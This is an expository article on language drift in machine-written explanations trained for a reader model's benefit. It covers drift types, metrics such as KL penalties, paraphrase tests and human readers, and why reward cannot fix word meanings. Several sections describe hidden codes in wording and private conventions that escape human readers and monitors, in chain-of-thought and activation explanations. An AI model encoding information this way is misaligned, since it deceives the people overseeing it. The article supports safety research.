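# Language drift in machine-generated explanations trained for usefulness

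## Explanations as text that a model is trained to make useful

In language drift, a model's text moves away from the form or meaning of ordinary human language as the model is trained for some other goal. This matters most when people want to read the text as an explanation. Engineers can train a language model to write explanations without giving it examples of good ones. A second model uses each explanation for a task, such as predicting an answer, and the first model receives a reward based on how well the second performs. Researchers have applied this method to summaries of news sentences, the reasoning steps that precede an answer, and descriptions of the internal states of neural networks. In its basic form, the method measures how much the text helps another model, but not whether a person who reads it would come away with a correct belief.

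### A writer, a reader and no correct sentence

Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence from a review, "A deeply moving storyline," is objective or subjective. One model, the writer, receives the sentence and produces an explanation, such as "This review expresses personal feelings." Another model, the reader, receives only the explanation and assigns a probability to each answer. The correct answer is known, but there is no reference explanation for the writer to copy. If the reader gives the correct answer a high probability, training makes the writer more likely to produce that explanation again. The example is adapted from *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), in which the reader also has access to the review. Withholding the review makes this version stricter, because the reader's only information about the review comes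 from the explanation.

Some notation makes the set-up easier to handle. Let x be the input (the review sentence), z the explanation and y the outcome (the answer). The writer is a probability distribution q(z | x) over possible explanations of x, and the reader is a probability distribution p(y | z) over outcomes. A common choice of reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true outcome:

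r = ln p(y | z)

The reward is about −0.11 when the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, −0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and −2.30 when the reader is misled into giving it only 0.1. The highest possible reward is zero.

The explanation z is latent text, meaning text that the mathematics treats as an unobserved variable between input and outcome. The probability that writer and reader together give to the outcome is a sum over everything the writer might have written:

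p(y | x) = Σ q(z | x) · p(y | z), summed over all z

Computing this sum is infeasible because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so training uses samples instead. The sum also shows that there is no single right z. Hu and colleagues illustrate latent text with a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. "She ate a mouse" fits the gap, but so would a sentence about a bowl of milk, and the data don't record which is correct.

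Systems differ in the outcome they use and in whether the reader is trained alongside the writer. The outcome may be the input itself, in which case the reader has to reconstruct x from the text. The reader may be frozen, with fixed parameters, so that it responds to words as its earlier training taught it to. It may instead be co-trained, with parameters that change alongside the writer's, so that its response to a word can change while the writer changes when to use that word.

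The arrangement is older than large language models. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews research on emergent communication, in which artificial agents learn to communicate by solving tasks together. It traces the field's best-known exercise, the referential game, to work by Lewis in 1969. In this game, a sender sees a target image and produces a message, and a receiver must pick the target out of a pool of images using only that message. In a generative variant, the receiver has to reconstruct the target or its attributes. Much of this research lets the agents invent an artificial language, so their messages have no human meaning to lose. Drift becomes possible in the branch that Brandizzi calls human-centered, where the agents start from English or another human language.

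### Why anyone trains text this way

Engineers could train a model to imitate good explanations if they had enough of them, but large collections are rare. For step-by-step reasoning, Hu and colleagues note, the demonstrations are usually written by hand or generated by a prompted language model. Handwritten demonstrations are expensive, and generated ones are only as good as the model that produces them. Answers for judging whether an explanation was useful are much easier to get. A labelled dataset already contains them, and when the task is to reconstruct the input, the input is the answer, so any collection of raw sentences will do.

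Scoring also needs no human judge, because a computer can calculate the reader's probability for the true outcome millions of times over. Training explanations this way can improve accuracy. With a language model of six billion parameters and only ten labelled examples, the method of Hu and colleagues beat ordinary supervised training on the subjectivity task by 10.9 percentage points. That figure measures only the accuracy of the answers, so it would be the same if the intermediate sentences had been badly worded but led to the same answers.

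### Language models, policy gradients and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short sentence have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 0.01. A pretrained language model has already learned such probabilities from a large body of text, mostly written by people. It can serve as the starting point for the writer, which then begins with fluent prose, and it can also be used to measure how ordinary a given sentence is. A high probability means that the sentence resembles the training text, but the sentence may still be false of the input x.

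Training the writer on its reward runs into a technical difficulty. Neural networks usually learn by calculus: the training procedure works out how a small change in each parameter would change the score. A choice between two words is not a small change, and the calculation breaks off at the point where the writer picks one. A policy-gradient update gets round this by trial and error. The writer samples an explanation, the reader's performance supplies a reward, and the procedure adjusts the writer's parameters so that the sampled explanation becomes more probable if it did better than a baseline and less probable if it did worse. In symbols, the update is proportional to

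(r − b) · ∇ ln q(z | x)

where b is the baseline, often the average reward, and ∇ ln q(z | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes z more likely. Suppose the writer chooses equally often between two sentences, one of which earns −0.1 and the other −0.7. The average is −0.4, so the better sentence gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one a push of −0.3.

Training on a reward pushes a model towards one output over another only if their rewards differ. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with a language model prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100. Before this training, the model strongly favoured some numbers. Every valid number earned the same reward, so the expected gradient among the valid numbers was zero. After training with a standard policy-gradient method, most outputs were valid, but the distribution was still highly skewed. Likewise, if two sentences in an explanation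 serve the reader equally well, training would not tend to favour the one that a person would find clearer.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a writer q and a fixed language model p₀, which here has the role of reference model, it is

D(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(z) · ln [q(z) / p₀(z)], summed over all z

In words: take the texts that the writer actually produces, ask for each how much more probable it is under the writer than under the reference model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Suppose that only two words can follow "The film was": the reference model gives "moving" a probability of 0.99 and "blue" a probability of 0.01. Suppose further that the writer has come to use each word half the time, because the reader has found some use for "blue". Then

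D(q ‖ p₀) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61

Almost all of the total comes from the word that is unlikely under the reference model. If the writer went back to using the two words as often as the reference model does, the divergence would be zero. The measure is not symmetric (swapping the two distributions gives about 0.64), and a KL penalty in this setting puts the writer first. For scale, the untrained model's outputs in the random-number experiment had a divergence of 3.37 from an even spread. Hu and colleagues reduced this to about 0.0001 by training the model to match a target distribution rather than simply maximize reward.

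If the reward includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the writer and the reference model, training balances how much the text helps the reader against whether the reference model might plausibly have produced it.

### An early case: compressing sentences

Miao and Blunsom (2016), in *Language as a Latent Variable*, built a system with all of these parts before large language models existed. Their writer receives a news sentence and produces a shorter one. Their reader, which is co-trained, has to rebuild the original sentence from the short version, so the outcome y is the input x. A language model trained beforehand on news sentences supplies the yardstick, and the system as a whole maximizes

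E[ln p(x | z)] − λ · D(q(z | x) ‖ p₀(z))

where E stands for the average over the writer's samples. The authors themselves describe the writer as an agent that takes actions by choosing words, and the reconstruction model as its reward function.

With λ set to 1, the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original sentence, but Miao and Blunsom used 0.1 in all their experiments. Their language model gave short sentences higher probability, so the full penalty pushed the writer towards very short compressions. The reader would then gradually learn to predict each word of the original from the words it had already produced, and to make little use of the compression. The weight on ordinary language was therefore a compromise from the start, because setting it too high made the text lose the information it was meant to carry.

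Besides the penalty, two other parts of the design kept the text from drifting. In the reconstruction part of the system, the writer could only copy words from the source sentence, so it usually chose among 20 to 50 words instead of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The writer also shared its copying mechanism with a companion model that learned from labelled pairs, each consisting of the first sentence of a news article and the article's headline. Miao and Blunsom write that the labels were needed because, without supervision, the latent space "could encode almost anything".

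With these supports, the method worked. Miao and Blunsom scored the output by ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a machine summary shares with the human headline. With 500,000 labelled pairs, the companion model alone scored 29.1, and reconstruction training on 3.8 million sentences without headlines raised this to 30.1. An earlier system by Rush and colleagues scored 29.8 with all 3.8 million labelled pairs. When Miao and Blunsom used all the pairs, adding the reconstruction objective raised the score from 32.3 to 34.2. Raw text and a reader could therefore replace many of the labels, but not all, since every reported system used at least 500,000 labelled pairs.

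The sample outputs are more uneven than the scores. For a sentence about the Sri Lankan government closing schools as a military campaign escalated, the full system produced "sri lanka closes government schools", which is as good as the headline. Restricted to copying, it produced "sri lankan government closure schools escalated". That string has several words that would help a reader rebuild the source, and a person can half guess the story from it, but it isn't a sentence. This one example doesn't show that the reconstruction reward is to blame, since the model trained only on labelled pairs produced an equally garbled line about the same event. ROUGE scores can't show it either, because they measure shared words, and a list of the right keywords scores well whether or not it makes sense.

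### Reading the text as an honest account

A garbled headline does little harm, but the stakes are higher in a proposal for safe AI from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, and his collaborators. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats statements in ordinary language as hypotheses about the world, estimates the probability of each from the data, and can return the statements behind a prediction as an explanation. People would read those statements as an honest account of why the system made the prediction. Many of the statements are latent text, meaning that the data may record that someone made a claim but not whether it is true. If the words no longer mean what people take them to mean, the explanation misleads even when every probability is accurate for the words'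 new meanings. Bengio and colleagues therefore list adequate semantics among their assumptions and say that any concrete implementation should test it. After a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio named this as a part of the programme that might prove hard. He said he had arguments that the meaning of the latent variables should not drift, but could not completely rule it out.

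Miao and Blunsom used a restricted vocabulary, a language model and at least half a million human-written headlines to keep their summaries close to English. Someone who wants explanations of things that no human has yet explained will have no comparable human-written examples. Which properties of human language survive when a model learns to write for a reader's benefit, and what preserves them?

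## What counts as language drift, and how it is measured

A text can stay grammatical while its words change meaning, and it can be grammatical and true but still lead a person to the wrong conclusion. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) gave these failures separate names in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Their experiments used a referential game with pairs of simple synthetic scenes, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny.

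Structural drift, as they define it, is a loss of fluency and grammaticality relative to natural language. Semantic drift occurs when the words, taken literally, no longer describe the target. Pragmatic drift occurs when the text is fluent and literally true, but a person would interpret it differently from the trained reader, whose interpretation determines the writer's success. If the trained reader turns a text z into probabilities p(y | z), and a person would turn the same text into probabilities p_H(y | z), pragmatic drift is the gap between these two distributions.

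Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, separate structural drift, which they call syntactic, from semantic drift. They imagine a writer that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint on its language, it might write "floopy globber". If it only has to produce plausible English, it might write "democracy is a political system", as long as the reader has learned what that sentence stands for. If it also has to respect the meaning of its words, it might write "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

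### One scene in four descriptions

Suppose the target picture shows a girl in a small hat, sitting on the grass beside a dog. The other picture shows the same girl alone on the grass in an enormous sun hat. The table gives four descriptions of the target, each with a habit that would let a co-trained reader pick the target.

| Description | The trained reader's habit | Classification |
|---|---|---|
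| "A girl sits on the grass beside a dog." | Takes the words as a person would | No drift |
| "girl grass grass dog dog beside" | Responds to "dog" and needs no grammar | Structural drift |
| "A girl sits on the grass beside a kettle." | Treats "kettle" as the word for a dog | Semantic drift |
| "A girl is wearing a hat." | Chooses the picture with a dog whenever this sentence appears | Pragmatic drift |

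All four descriptions could earn the same reward. A person would identify the target from the first and could probably guess it from the second. The kettle would puzzle anyone, since neither picture contains one. The sentence about the hat is true of the target, but most people would choose the other picture because its enormous hat seems more likely to be mentioned.

Lazaridou and colleagues found a milder case in their data. In one game the writer produced "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the co-trained reader chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the two models had developed a private convention, under which the sentence might mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or even that the target image has darker pixels.

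They also tested whether pragmatic drift can arise without the other two kinds. They trained a writer only to choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent English and accurate. At first, human readers picked the right scene 92 percent of the time and the co-trained reader 88 percent. When training could also change the image-processing parts of both models, the co-trained reader's success rose to 96 percent and the human readers' fell to 88.

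### Four things that resemble drift

"Girl on grass with dog" is compressed like a headline, without articles or a verb, and anyone who reads headlines can restore the full sentence. The repetitions in "girl grass grass dog dog beside" follow no shared convention, so they count as drift. Some cases are borderline, such as "sri lankan government closure schools escalated", from Miao and Blunsom's system.

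Specialist vocabulary can also make a text hard to read. Many people would not understand "A girl sits beside a brindle lurcher", but a dictionary explains that the dog is a greyhound cross with a streaked coat. A dictionary would not explain the new meaning of "kettle", because only one writer and one reader share it.

In a confabulation, the words keep their usual meanings and the claim is unsupported or false. For example, "A girl sits on the grass beside a dog that has just fetched a stick" is a confabulation if the picture it describes shows no stick. Real examples come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In an NLA, a writer describes an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text, and a reader reconstructs those numbers from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders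 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report an explanation that named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as a reference in the text, which was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that work.

One sentence is not enough to tell confabulation from semantic drift. If "kettle" appears in a description of a dog, it could be a false claim about a kettle or a new word for the dog, and only the pattern across many descriptions can show which. Lee and colleagues found such a pattern in a game where a writer model translated French into English and a reader model translated the English into German. The human reference contained "child" in 35 examples, and one writer used "punk" in 15 of them. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the reader still produced "kind", the German for child. No training text linked "punk" with "child", so the two models must have learned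 the new meaning during their joint training.

An explanation can contain a hidden code and still be grammatical and true. Suppose the writer begins with "A girl sits" when the dog is awake and "There is a girl sitting" when the dog is asleep. A person could choose the right picture from either sentence, but only the trained reader would learn whether the dog was asleep. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider whether the punctuation, word choice or phrasing of the reasoning a model writes before its answer might similarly carry information that helps the model but that people cannot follow.

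Hidden codes overlap with pragmatic drift. If a reader learns from "A girl is wearing a hat" that there is a dog, the sentence is an example of both. Pragmatic drift can also occur without a hidden code, as when a reader takes "some of the children are sitting" to allow that all of them are, while people infer that at least one is standing.

### Scores that a computer can calculate

The simplest measure of structural drift is ln p₀(z), the log-probability of the text under a pretrained language model that is given only the text. The garbled description would score badly. The kettle sentence would score almost as well as the correct one, since people do sit beside kettles, and "democracy is a political system" would score well whatever the picture showed. Legitimate text can also score lower for using a rarer word, such as "lurcher" instead of "dog", and longer messages tend to score lower,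 as they did in Miao and Blunsom's system.

Lee and colleagues found a case in which this measure ranked two writers incorrectly. They trained one writer with a language-model reward, and another with the same reward plus a reward for matching the picture that went with each sentence. Their language model gave slightly higher probability to the first writer's English, even though it was further from the human translations.

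To measure semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues use ln p(z | x), the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that also receives the target image x. Such a model would give the kettle a low probability because the picture contains no kettle, but it would also give the garbled text a low probability, so a low score alone does not show which kind of drift has occurred. Comparing this score with the score without the image helps a little, though the comparison is rough because the two scores come from different language models. For a writer trained only on captions, the average score rose from −8.63 without the image to −7.72 with it, as one would expect if the messages fitted their pictures. For a writer trained mainly on the reader's success, with captioning at a tenth of the weight, it fell from −18.08 to −19.67. One of that writer's messages was "mike is jenny on the the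 tent".

The captioning model is also limited because it receives only the target, not the picture from which the reader must distinguish it, so it would rate "A girl is wearing a hat" highly. Building the model also requires many human descriptions of similar objects, and nobody has such descriptions for the activations inside a neural network.

Overlap measures compare the message directly with human references, for example by counting the share of its content words, and of its three-word sequences, that also occur in the reference. If the reference is "A girl sits on the grass beside a dog", the garbled description matches on every word but on none of its three-word sequences. The kettle sentence matches on three of its four content words and six of its seven sequences, although the one word that distinguishes the pictures is wrong. "A puppy is next to a child on the lawn" is a fair description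 but scores zero on both measures.

BLEU, the usual score in machine translation, combines matches of one to four words and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) uses BLEU against English references as its overall measure of drift, on the grounds that the score captures basic variation in syntax and meaning. Brandizzi points out that the study included no human evaluation. The writers in Lee and colleagues' game tended to repeat a word until the message became excessively long, which lowers BLEU whatever else the message contains. Lee and colleagues therefore allowed no English message to be longer than its French source. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also restricts the drift, as *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* notes of a similar limit.

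Overlap with references cannot rule out pragmatic drift. In the experiment with human captions, every message was a copy of a reference, so the overlap would have been perfect even as the models' conventions moved away from human ones.

### Judges and other readers

A language model can also act as a judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one model to rate how well their NLA explanations were written, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract checkable claims and compare them with the text that had produced the activation. The two ratings measure different things, since a well-written explanation may be false. They describe the claim judge as generally reliable, with some misclassifications. Two of them also graded 186 explanations by hand on a separate question, whether the explanation indicated that the model suspected a test, and agreed with the judge on 97 percent.

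That agreement covers one narrow question. A judge that takes words in their ordinary sense would mark "kettle" as a false claim but would not reveal that the writer uses the word for every dog. Many explanations also include claims about what a model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked against a source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore limit their findings on confabulation to claims about the input text.

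The most direct way to test whether people understand a text is to have them read it, but the result depends on the task they are given. Brandizzi describes an early study by Andreas and Klein that measured how often a description led to the right choice in the game and how fluent people found the sentence on its own. A fluency rating would not reveal the problem in the kettle example, and success in the game could hide bad grammar. Readers can also learn a writer's habits. To prevent this, Lazaridou and colleagues, who collected 400 human choices for each writer, mixed messages from similar writers within a session.

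One proxy for pragmatic drift is the co-trained reader's success rate minus the human success rate. It can be computed without knowing what the private conventions are, but it also reflects people's greater skill at reading English. When the message was a human caption chosen at random, people succeeded 81 percent of the time and the trained reader 74 percent. A writer and reader could therefore develop some private conventions before the difference became positive.

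Lazaridou and colleagues also used the human choices to test whether each automatic score predicted human success on individual messages, separately for nine writers. Overlap in single words significantly predicted success for six writers, overlap in three-word sequences for five, and the plain language-model score for three. The score from the captioning model, which they had chosen to measure semantic drift, did not significantly predict success for any of them. With only a few hundred choices per writer, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but the result gives little reason to use that score in place of human readers.

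Testing a writer with a new artificial reader costs less than testing it with people. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) uses a game about coloured shapes to compare a writer's success with the reader used in its training and with a reader trained separately. Writers did well on new games with the familiar reader but worse with the unfamiliar one, so they had adapted to one reader and not just to the training examples. Those with large vocabularies rarely used words for shapes or colours. A separate reader can expose a private convention unless it has learned the same convention from similar training.

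### The paraphrase test

A sentence with a hidden code may be fluent, true and close to a human reference, so most of these measures would pass it. The paraphrase test changes the wording, keeps the meaning, and checks whether the reader's score falls. If S(z) is the score on the original text and T(z) is the reworded text, the quantity of interest is the average drop:

drop = E[S(z)] − E[S(T(z))]

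In the example of the sleeping dog, the trained reader could always tell from the opening words whether the dog was asleep. A paraphraser that did not know the code would choose between "A girl sits" and "There is a girl sitting" for reasons unrelated to the dog, and the reader's accuracy would fall from 100 percent to about 50 percent. Since no person would say that the paraphrase had changed the meaning, the lost information must have been in the wording.

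Lanham and colleagues applied the test to a 175-billion-parameter model that reasoned in writing before it answered multiple-choice questions. A language model reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning without seeing the question, since a paraphraser that knew the question might have improved the argument. The original model then continued from the reworded text to an answer. The researchers did not reword the later sentences, which almost always state the answer, because a paraphrase that contained the answer would prove nothing. On eight sets of questions, accuracy stayed close to its original level in nearly every condition, so the exact phrasing was unlikely to explain why written reasoning helped.

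The score can fall for reasons other than language drift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased NLA explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, with only small losses in reconstruction. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences caused larger losses. But these rewrites delete information that a person could have read, so the researchers do not count the losses as clear evidence of a code. A co-trained reader might also do worse because it has seen little text in the new style. Applying the same rewording to text from before the reward training would give a rough estimate of that effect.

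If the score does not fall after paraphrasing, it probably does not depend much on codes that the rewording would have destroyed. Other private conventions may survive. "Mike is wearing a hat" could trigger the same choice as "Mike has a hat", and a paraphraser that rearranged the kettle sentence might well leave the kettle in it. A writer could also pass on information by choosing which true facts to mention, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve that choice. Lanham and colleagues likewise say that each of their tests can help rule out one kind of failure, but that none is conclusive evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

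A stable score also does not show that the claims are true. "Next to the girl is a dog that recently retrieved a stick" repeats the false claim about the stick in new words. If mentioning a stick helps the reader, perhaps because training has linked sticks with grass, it can help just as much after the paraphrase. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction does not show that a description is true, because a false description can also hold enough information to recreate an activation.

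Testing whether the reader responds to a particular claim requires the reverse procedure, changing the claim while keeping the rest of the wording the same. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) flips a claim in an explanation and measures the drop in reconstruction. A large drop shows that the reader uses the claim but not that the claim is true, since the paper describes reconstructions that depend on wording whose stated content is false. A small drop is also hard to interpret. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a one-token edit turned the reconstructed activation by only 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction already missed the true activation by 22 degrees. Yet true explanations were specific enough for a stand-in model to pick the matching activation out of 40 in 95 percent of cases. A reader's score can therefore identify which activation a text describes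 but barely change when one of the text's claims is made false.

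## Why a reward for usefulness does not fix what words mean

A reader's score can stay high while the ordinary meaning of the text changes. Three premises explain why. First, the text affects the reward only through what the reader recovers from it. Second, the reader adapts to the writer. Third, if the writer reassigns its texts to different meanings, one to one, some reader can decode the new assignment perfectly. When all three hold, ordinary English and every consistent scrambling of it can earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot single out English. In real systems each premise can fail, which protects some of the ordinary meaning.

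### Twenty-four codes, one of them English

Suppose the writer sees a bull, a cow, a ram or a ewe, and sends the word "bull", "cow", "ram" or "ewe". The reader then picks an animal, and both models earn 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways for the writer to assign a word to each animal. In 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them, each animal has a different word, and for each of these codes a matching reader always chooses correctly. The table shows three of these codes.

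| Animal | English | Two words swapped | Every word moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | "bull" | "bull" | "cow" |
| Cow | "cow" | "cow" | "ram" |
| Ram | "ram" | "ewe" | "ewe" |
| Ewe | "ewe" | "ram" | "bull" |
| Reward with a matching reader | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 24 codes is English. Six keep the ordinary meaning of two words, eight keep the meaning of one, and nine keep none. With ten animals and ten words there would be 3,628,800 codes.

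The same reasoning applies to whole explanations. Let π be any one-to-one rearrangement of the possible texts. Replace the writer with one that sends π(z) wherever the old one sent z, and the reader with one that responds to π(z) as the old one responded to z. The expected reward was

Σ q(z | x) · ln p(y | z), summed over all z

and it is still the same sum, because every term survives under a new label.

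Researchers who train models to invent languages face this problem when they pair the models with new partners. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) describes games of "cheap talk", in which messages do not directly affect the reward. Such games typically have many equivalent but incompatible solutions. Two pairs of models could each score perfectly on the farm animals and then fail after swapping readers.

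A penalty for each message would break the first premise, since the reward would then depend on the text. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) relies on such penalties, and on some meanings being more common than others, to let separately trained models understand each other on the first attempt. But these penalties favour a code that gives the word with the lowest penalty to the most common animal, whatever the word means in English. A KL penalty also makes the reward depend on the text, but a text can have a low KL penalty without being true or keeping its ordinary meaning.

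### What a frozen reader rules out

If the reader understands English and is not trained further, 23 of the 24 codes stop working. For example, a writer that swapped "ram" and "ewe" would lose the reward for every sheep.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained models to bargain in English over books, hats and balls, first by imitating 5,808 human dialogues and then by rewarding good deals. They kept the partner model fixed during the reward training because updating both models had led them away from human language. The trained model's average score against its fixed partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations ending in agreement fell from 76.5 to 67.3 percent. Harder bargaining may explain some of this, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it does show that gains with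 a fixed partner don't always carry over to people.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) still uses a frozen reader. One model turns an activation into text, and a separate frozen model answers questions from that text alone. But a frozen model has a fixed response to every string, including strings that no person would write or understand. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find short prompts that improve a language model's performance, and one prompt for changing the sentiment of a text was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) found, for many ordinary prompts, unintelligible replacements that make a model behave much as the originals do.

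A private code would normally fail with a second reader, but these machine-made prompts often work on other models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reviews a somewhat reassuring finding by Rakotonirina and colleagues, in which the prompts that transferred best contained a larger proportion of English words. Still, a prompt can contain many English words without making sense to a person. A writer that starts with fluent prose may also be less likely to come across such prompts than a procedure that searches for them directly.

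A frozen reader gives even less protection when its task is coarse. Suppose it only has to tell cattle from sheep. The writer can then call a bull "bull" or "cow", and likewise has two usable words for each of the other three animals, so 16 codes score perfectly even though the reader still interprets the words as English.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied this problem in systems where a neural network identifies concepts in an image and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. The network corresponds to the writer, and the rules to a frozen reader. In one example, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous when the same network guides an ambulance, which may ignore red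 lights in an emergency and so may fail to stop for pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcuts" for solutions that reach the right answers through concepts with the wrong meanings, and they give a formula for counting them. For example, a model might have to decide whether the sum of three binary digits is odd or even. It can report each of the eight possible inputs as any of the four that have the same answer, so 4⁸ = 65,536 codes score perfectly, but only one reports the digits correctly. All eight inputs are already in the training data, so more examples would not help.

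If the rules are also learned, the concepts and the rules can be wrong together and still produce the right answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the analysis to this case, which corresponds to a co-trained reader. They found that existing methods often fail to recover the intended concepts and rules, even with several remedies combined. New combinations of inputs can sometimes expose the problem. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a system must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. A system with the wrong concepts and rule fits all the training data but outputs −1 for the missing combination.

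### Codes that a model is able to learn

The two models can easily learn any reassignment of meanings among four words, but an arbitrary reassignment among whole sentences would require them to memorize more sentence meanings than any training run could cover. Limited capacity and limited data therefore favour systematic codes, in which each part of a message has a stable role.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed both the effect of such limits and what they leave undecided. One model had to discover two attributes of a hidden object, such as its colour and shape, by questioning a second model that could see it. There were 64 objects, and the models communicated in symbols that had no prior meaning. They solved the training examples almost perfectly in every version. When both models had 64 symbols, the answering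 model mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a serial number for each object. This worked for only 25.6 percent of new objects. With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, success on new objects rose to 38.5 percent. It rose to 74.4 percent when the researchers limited the answering model to 4 symbols and removed its memory of earlier turns.

In this last version the code was systematic, because the restrictions had removed the irregular codes. The symbol X stood for the question about colour, and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue. But the names were still arbitrary. The symbols for the three questions could be reassigned in 6 ways, and those for the four answers to each question in 24, which makes 6 × 24³ = 82,944 versions of the same code with the same reward.

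Sometimes a restriction on the writer removes the wrong codes. Marconato and colleagues tested one that let each concept depend only on its own part of the input. They trained three kinds of system on the odd-or-even task and on adding handwritten digits. Between 83 and 100 percent of the successful models learned a shortcut without the restriction, and none did with it. The restriction suits digits in a sum, which are independent of one another, better than it suits the claims in an explanation. It also required complete data. On another addition task, where the training set included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, systems with the same restriction still learned shortcuts.

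### Why a pretrained writer might leave English

The reassignment argument shows that English has no advantage in reward, but training may not move a model away from English if it starts there. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives good support for this objection. It compared reinforcement learning with supervised training and found that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. If English already works, the solution closest to the starting model is to keep using it.

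A paraphrase test on one released NLA gives similar evidence. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewording by an outside model caused a loss equal to only 2.1 percent of the distance to another activation's explanation. The author concludes that private conventions do not explain the system's failure to tell true claims from false ones. But other parts of training influenced the writer along with the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a warm start on summaries written by Claude, followed by training with a KL penalty to keep the writer close to that style.

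A simple mathematical model also supports the objection. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed a game in which the writer sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The reader then pushes a button, which should be red for the triangle and blue for the square. Let w be the probability that the writer names the correct button, and u the probability that the reader pushes the button named. Together they succeed with probability

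w · u + (1 − w) · (1 − u)

because two reversals cancel out. When both models learn by small steps, w changes at a rate proportional to u − ½, and u at a rate proportional to w − ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with the reversed meanings if w + u is less than 1 at the start, and with the English ones if it is more than 1.

Suppose the writer starts at w = 0.3 and the reader at u = 0.6. The reader usually understands English, so the writer begins to improve. But the writer's messages are mostly wrong, so the reader gets worse faster than the writer improves. Once u falls below one half, the writer also learns to reverse the words' meanings. In this game, a good warm start is enough for the pair to converge on English, as happens when both probabilities start at 0.9.

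Real explanations face several pressures that the two-button game leaves out, including limits on length. If a writer has five words, "There is a dog sleeping" uses three of them on grammar, while "dog asleep girl hat grass" tells the reader more. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* mentions a question-asking model that shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". In such cases, grammatical English earns less reward than a clipped version, so a preference for nearby solutions only selects the nearest of the codes that earn more.

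Another pressure arises wherever English lets the writer choose freely between phrasings, and the code for the sleeping dog could begin this way. Suppose the writer happens to open with "A girl sits" 51 percent of the time when the dog is awake and 49 percent when it is asleep, and otherwise with "There is a girl sitting". A co-trained reader can learn this faint correlation, and the writer then gets slightly more reward by strengthening it. In the equations of Jacob and colleagues, w = u = ½ is a balance point from which small departures like this one grow exponentially. A warm start does not prevent this, because both openings are good English and neither is the correct way to say that the dog is awake.

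Chance can also change what words mean when nothing pulls the meanings back. The pair in the farm game could not easily swap "ram" and "ewe" directly, because halfway through the swap the reader would be guessing between the two sheep. But suppose the writer also has a fifth word, "kettle", that the game doesn't need. The writer occasionally sends it for a ewe by accident, and the co-trained reader learns what it stands for. Both words then bring the same reward, so the writer's use of them can drift by chance until it hardly ever sends "ewe". "Ewe" is then free to become a word for the ram. Through steps like these, the pair could reach any of the 24 codes with almost no loss of reward along the way.

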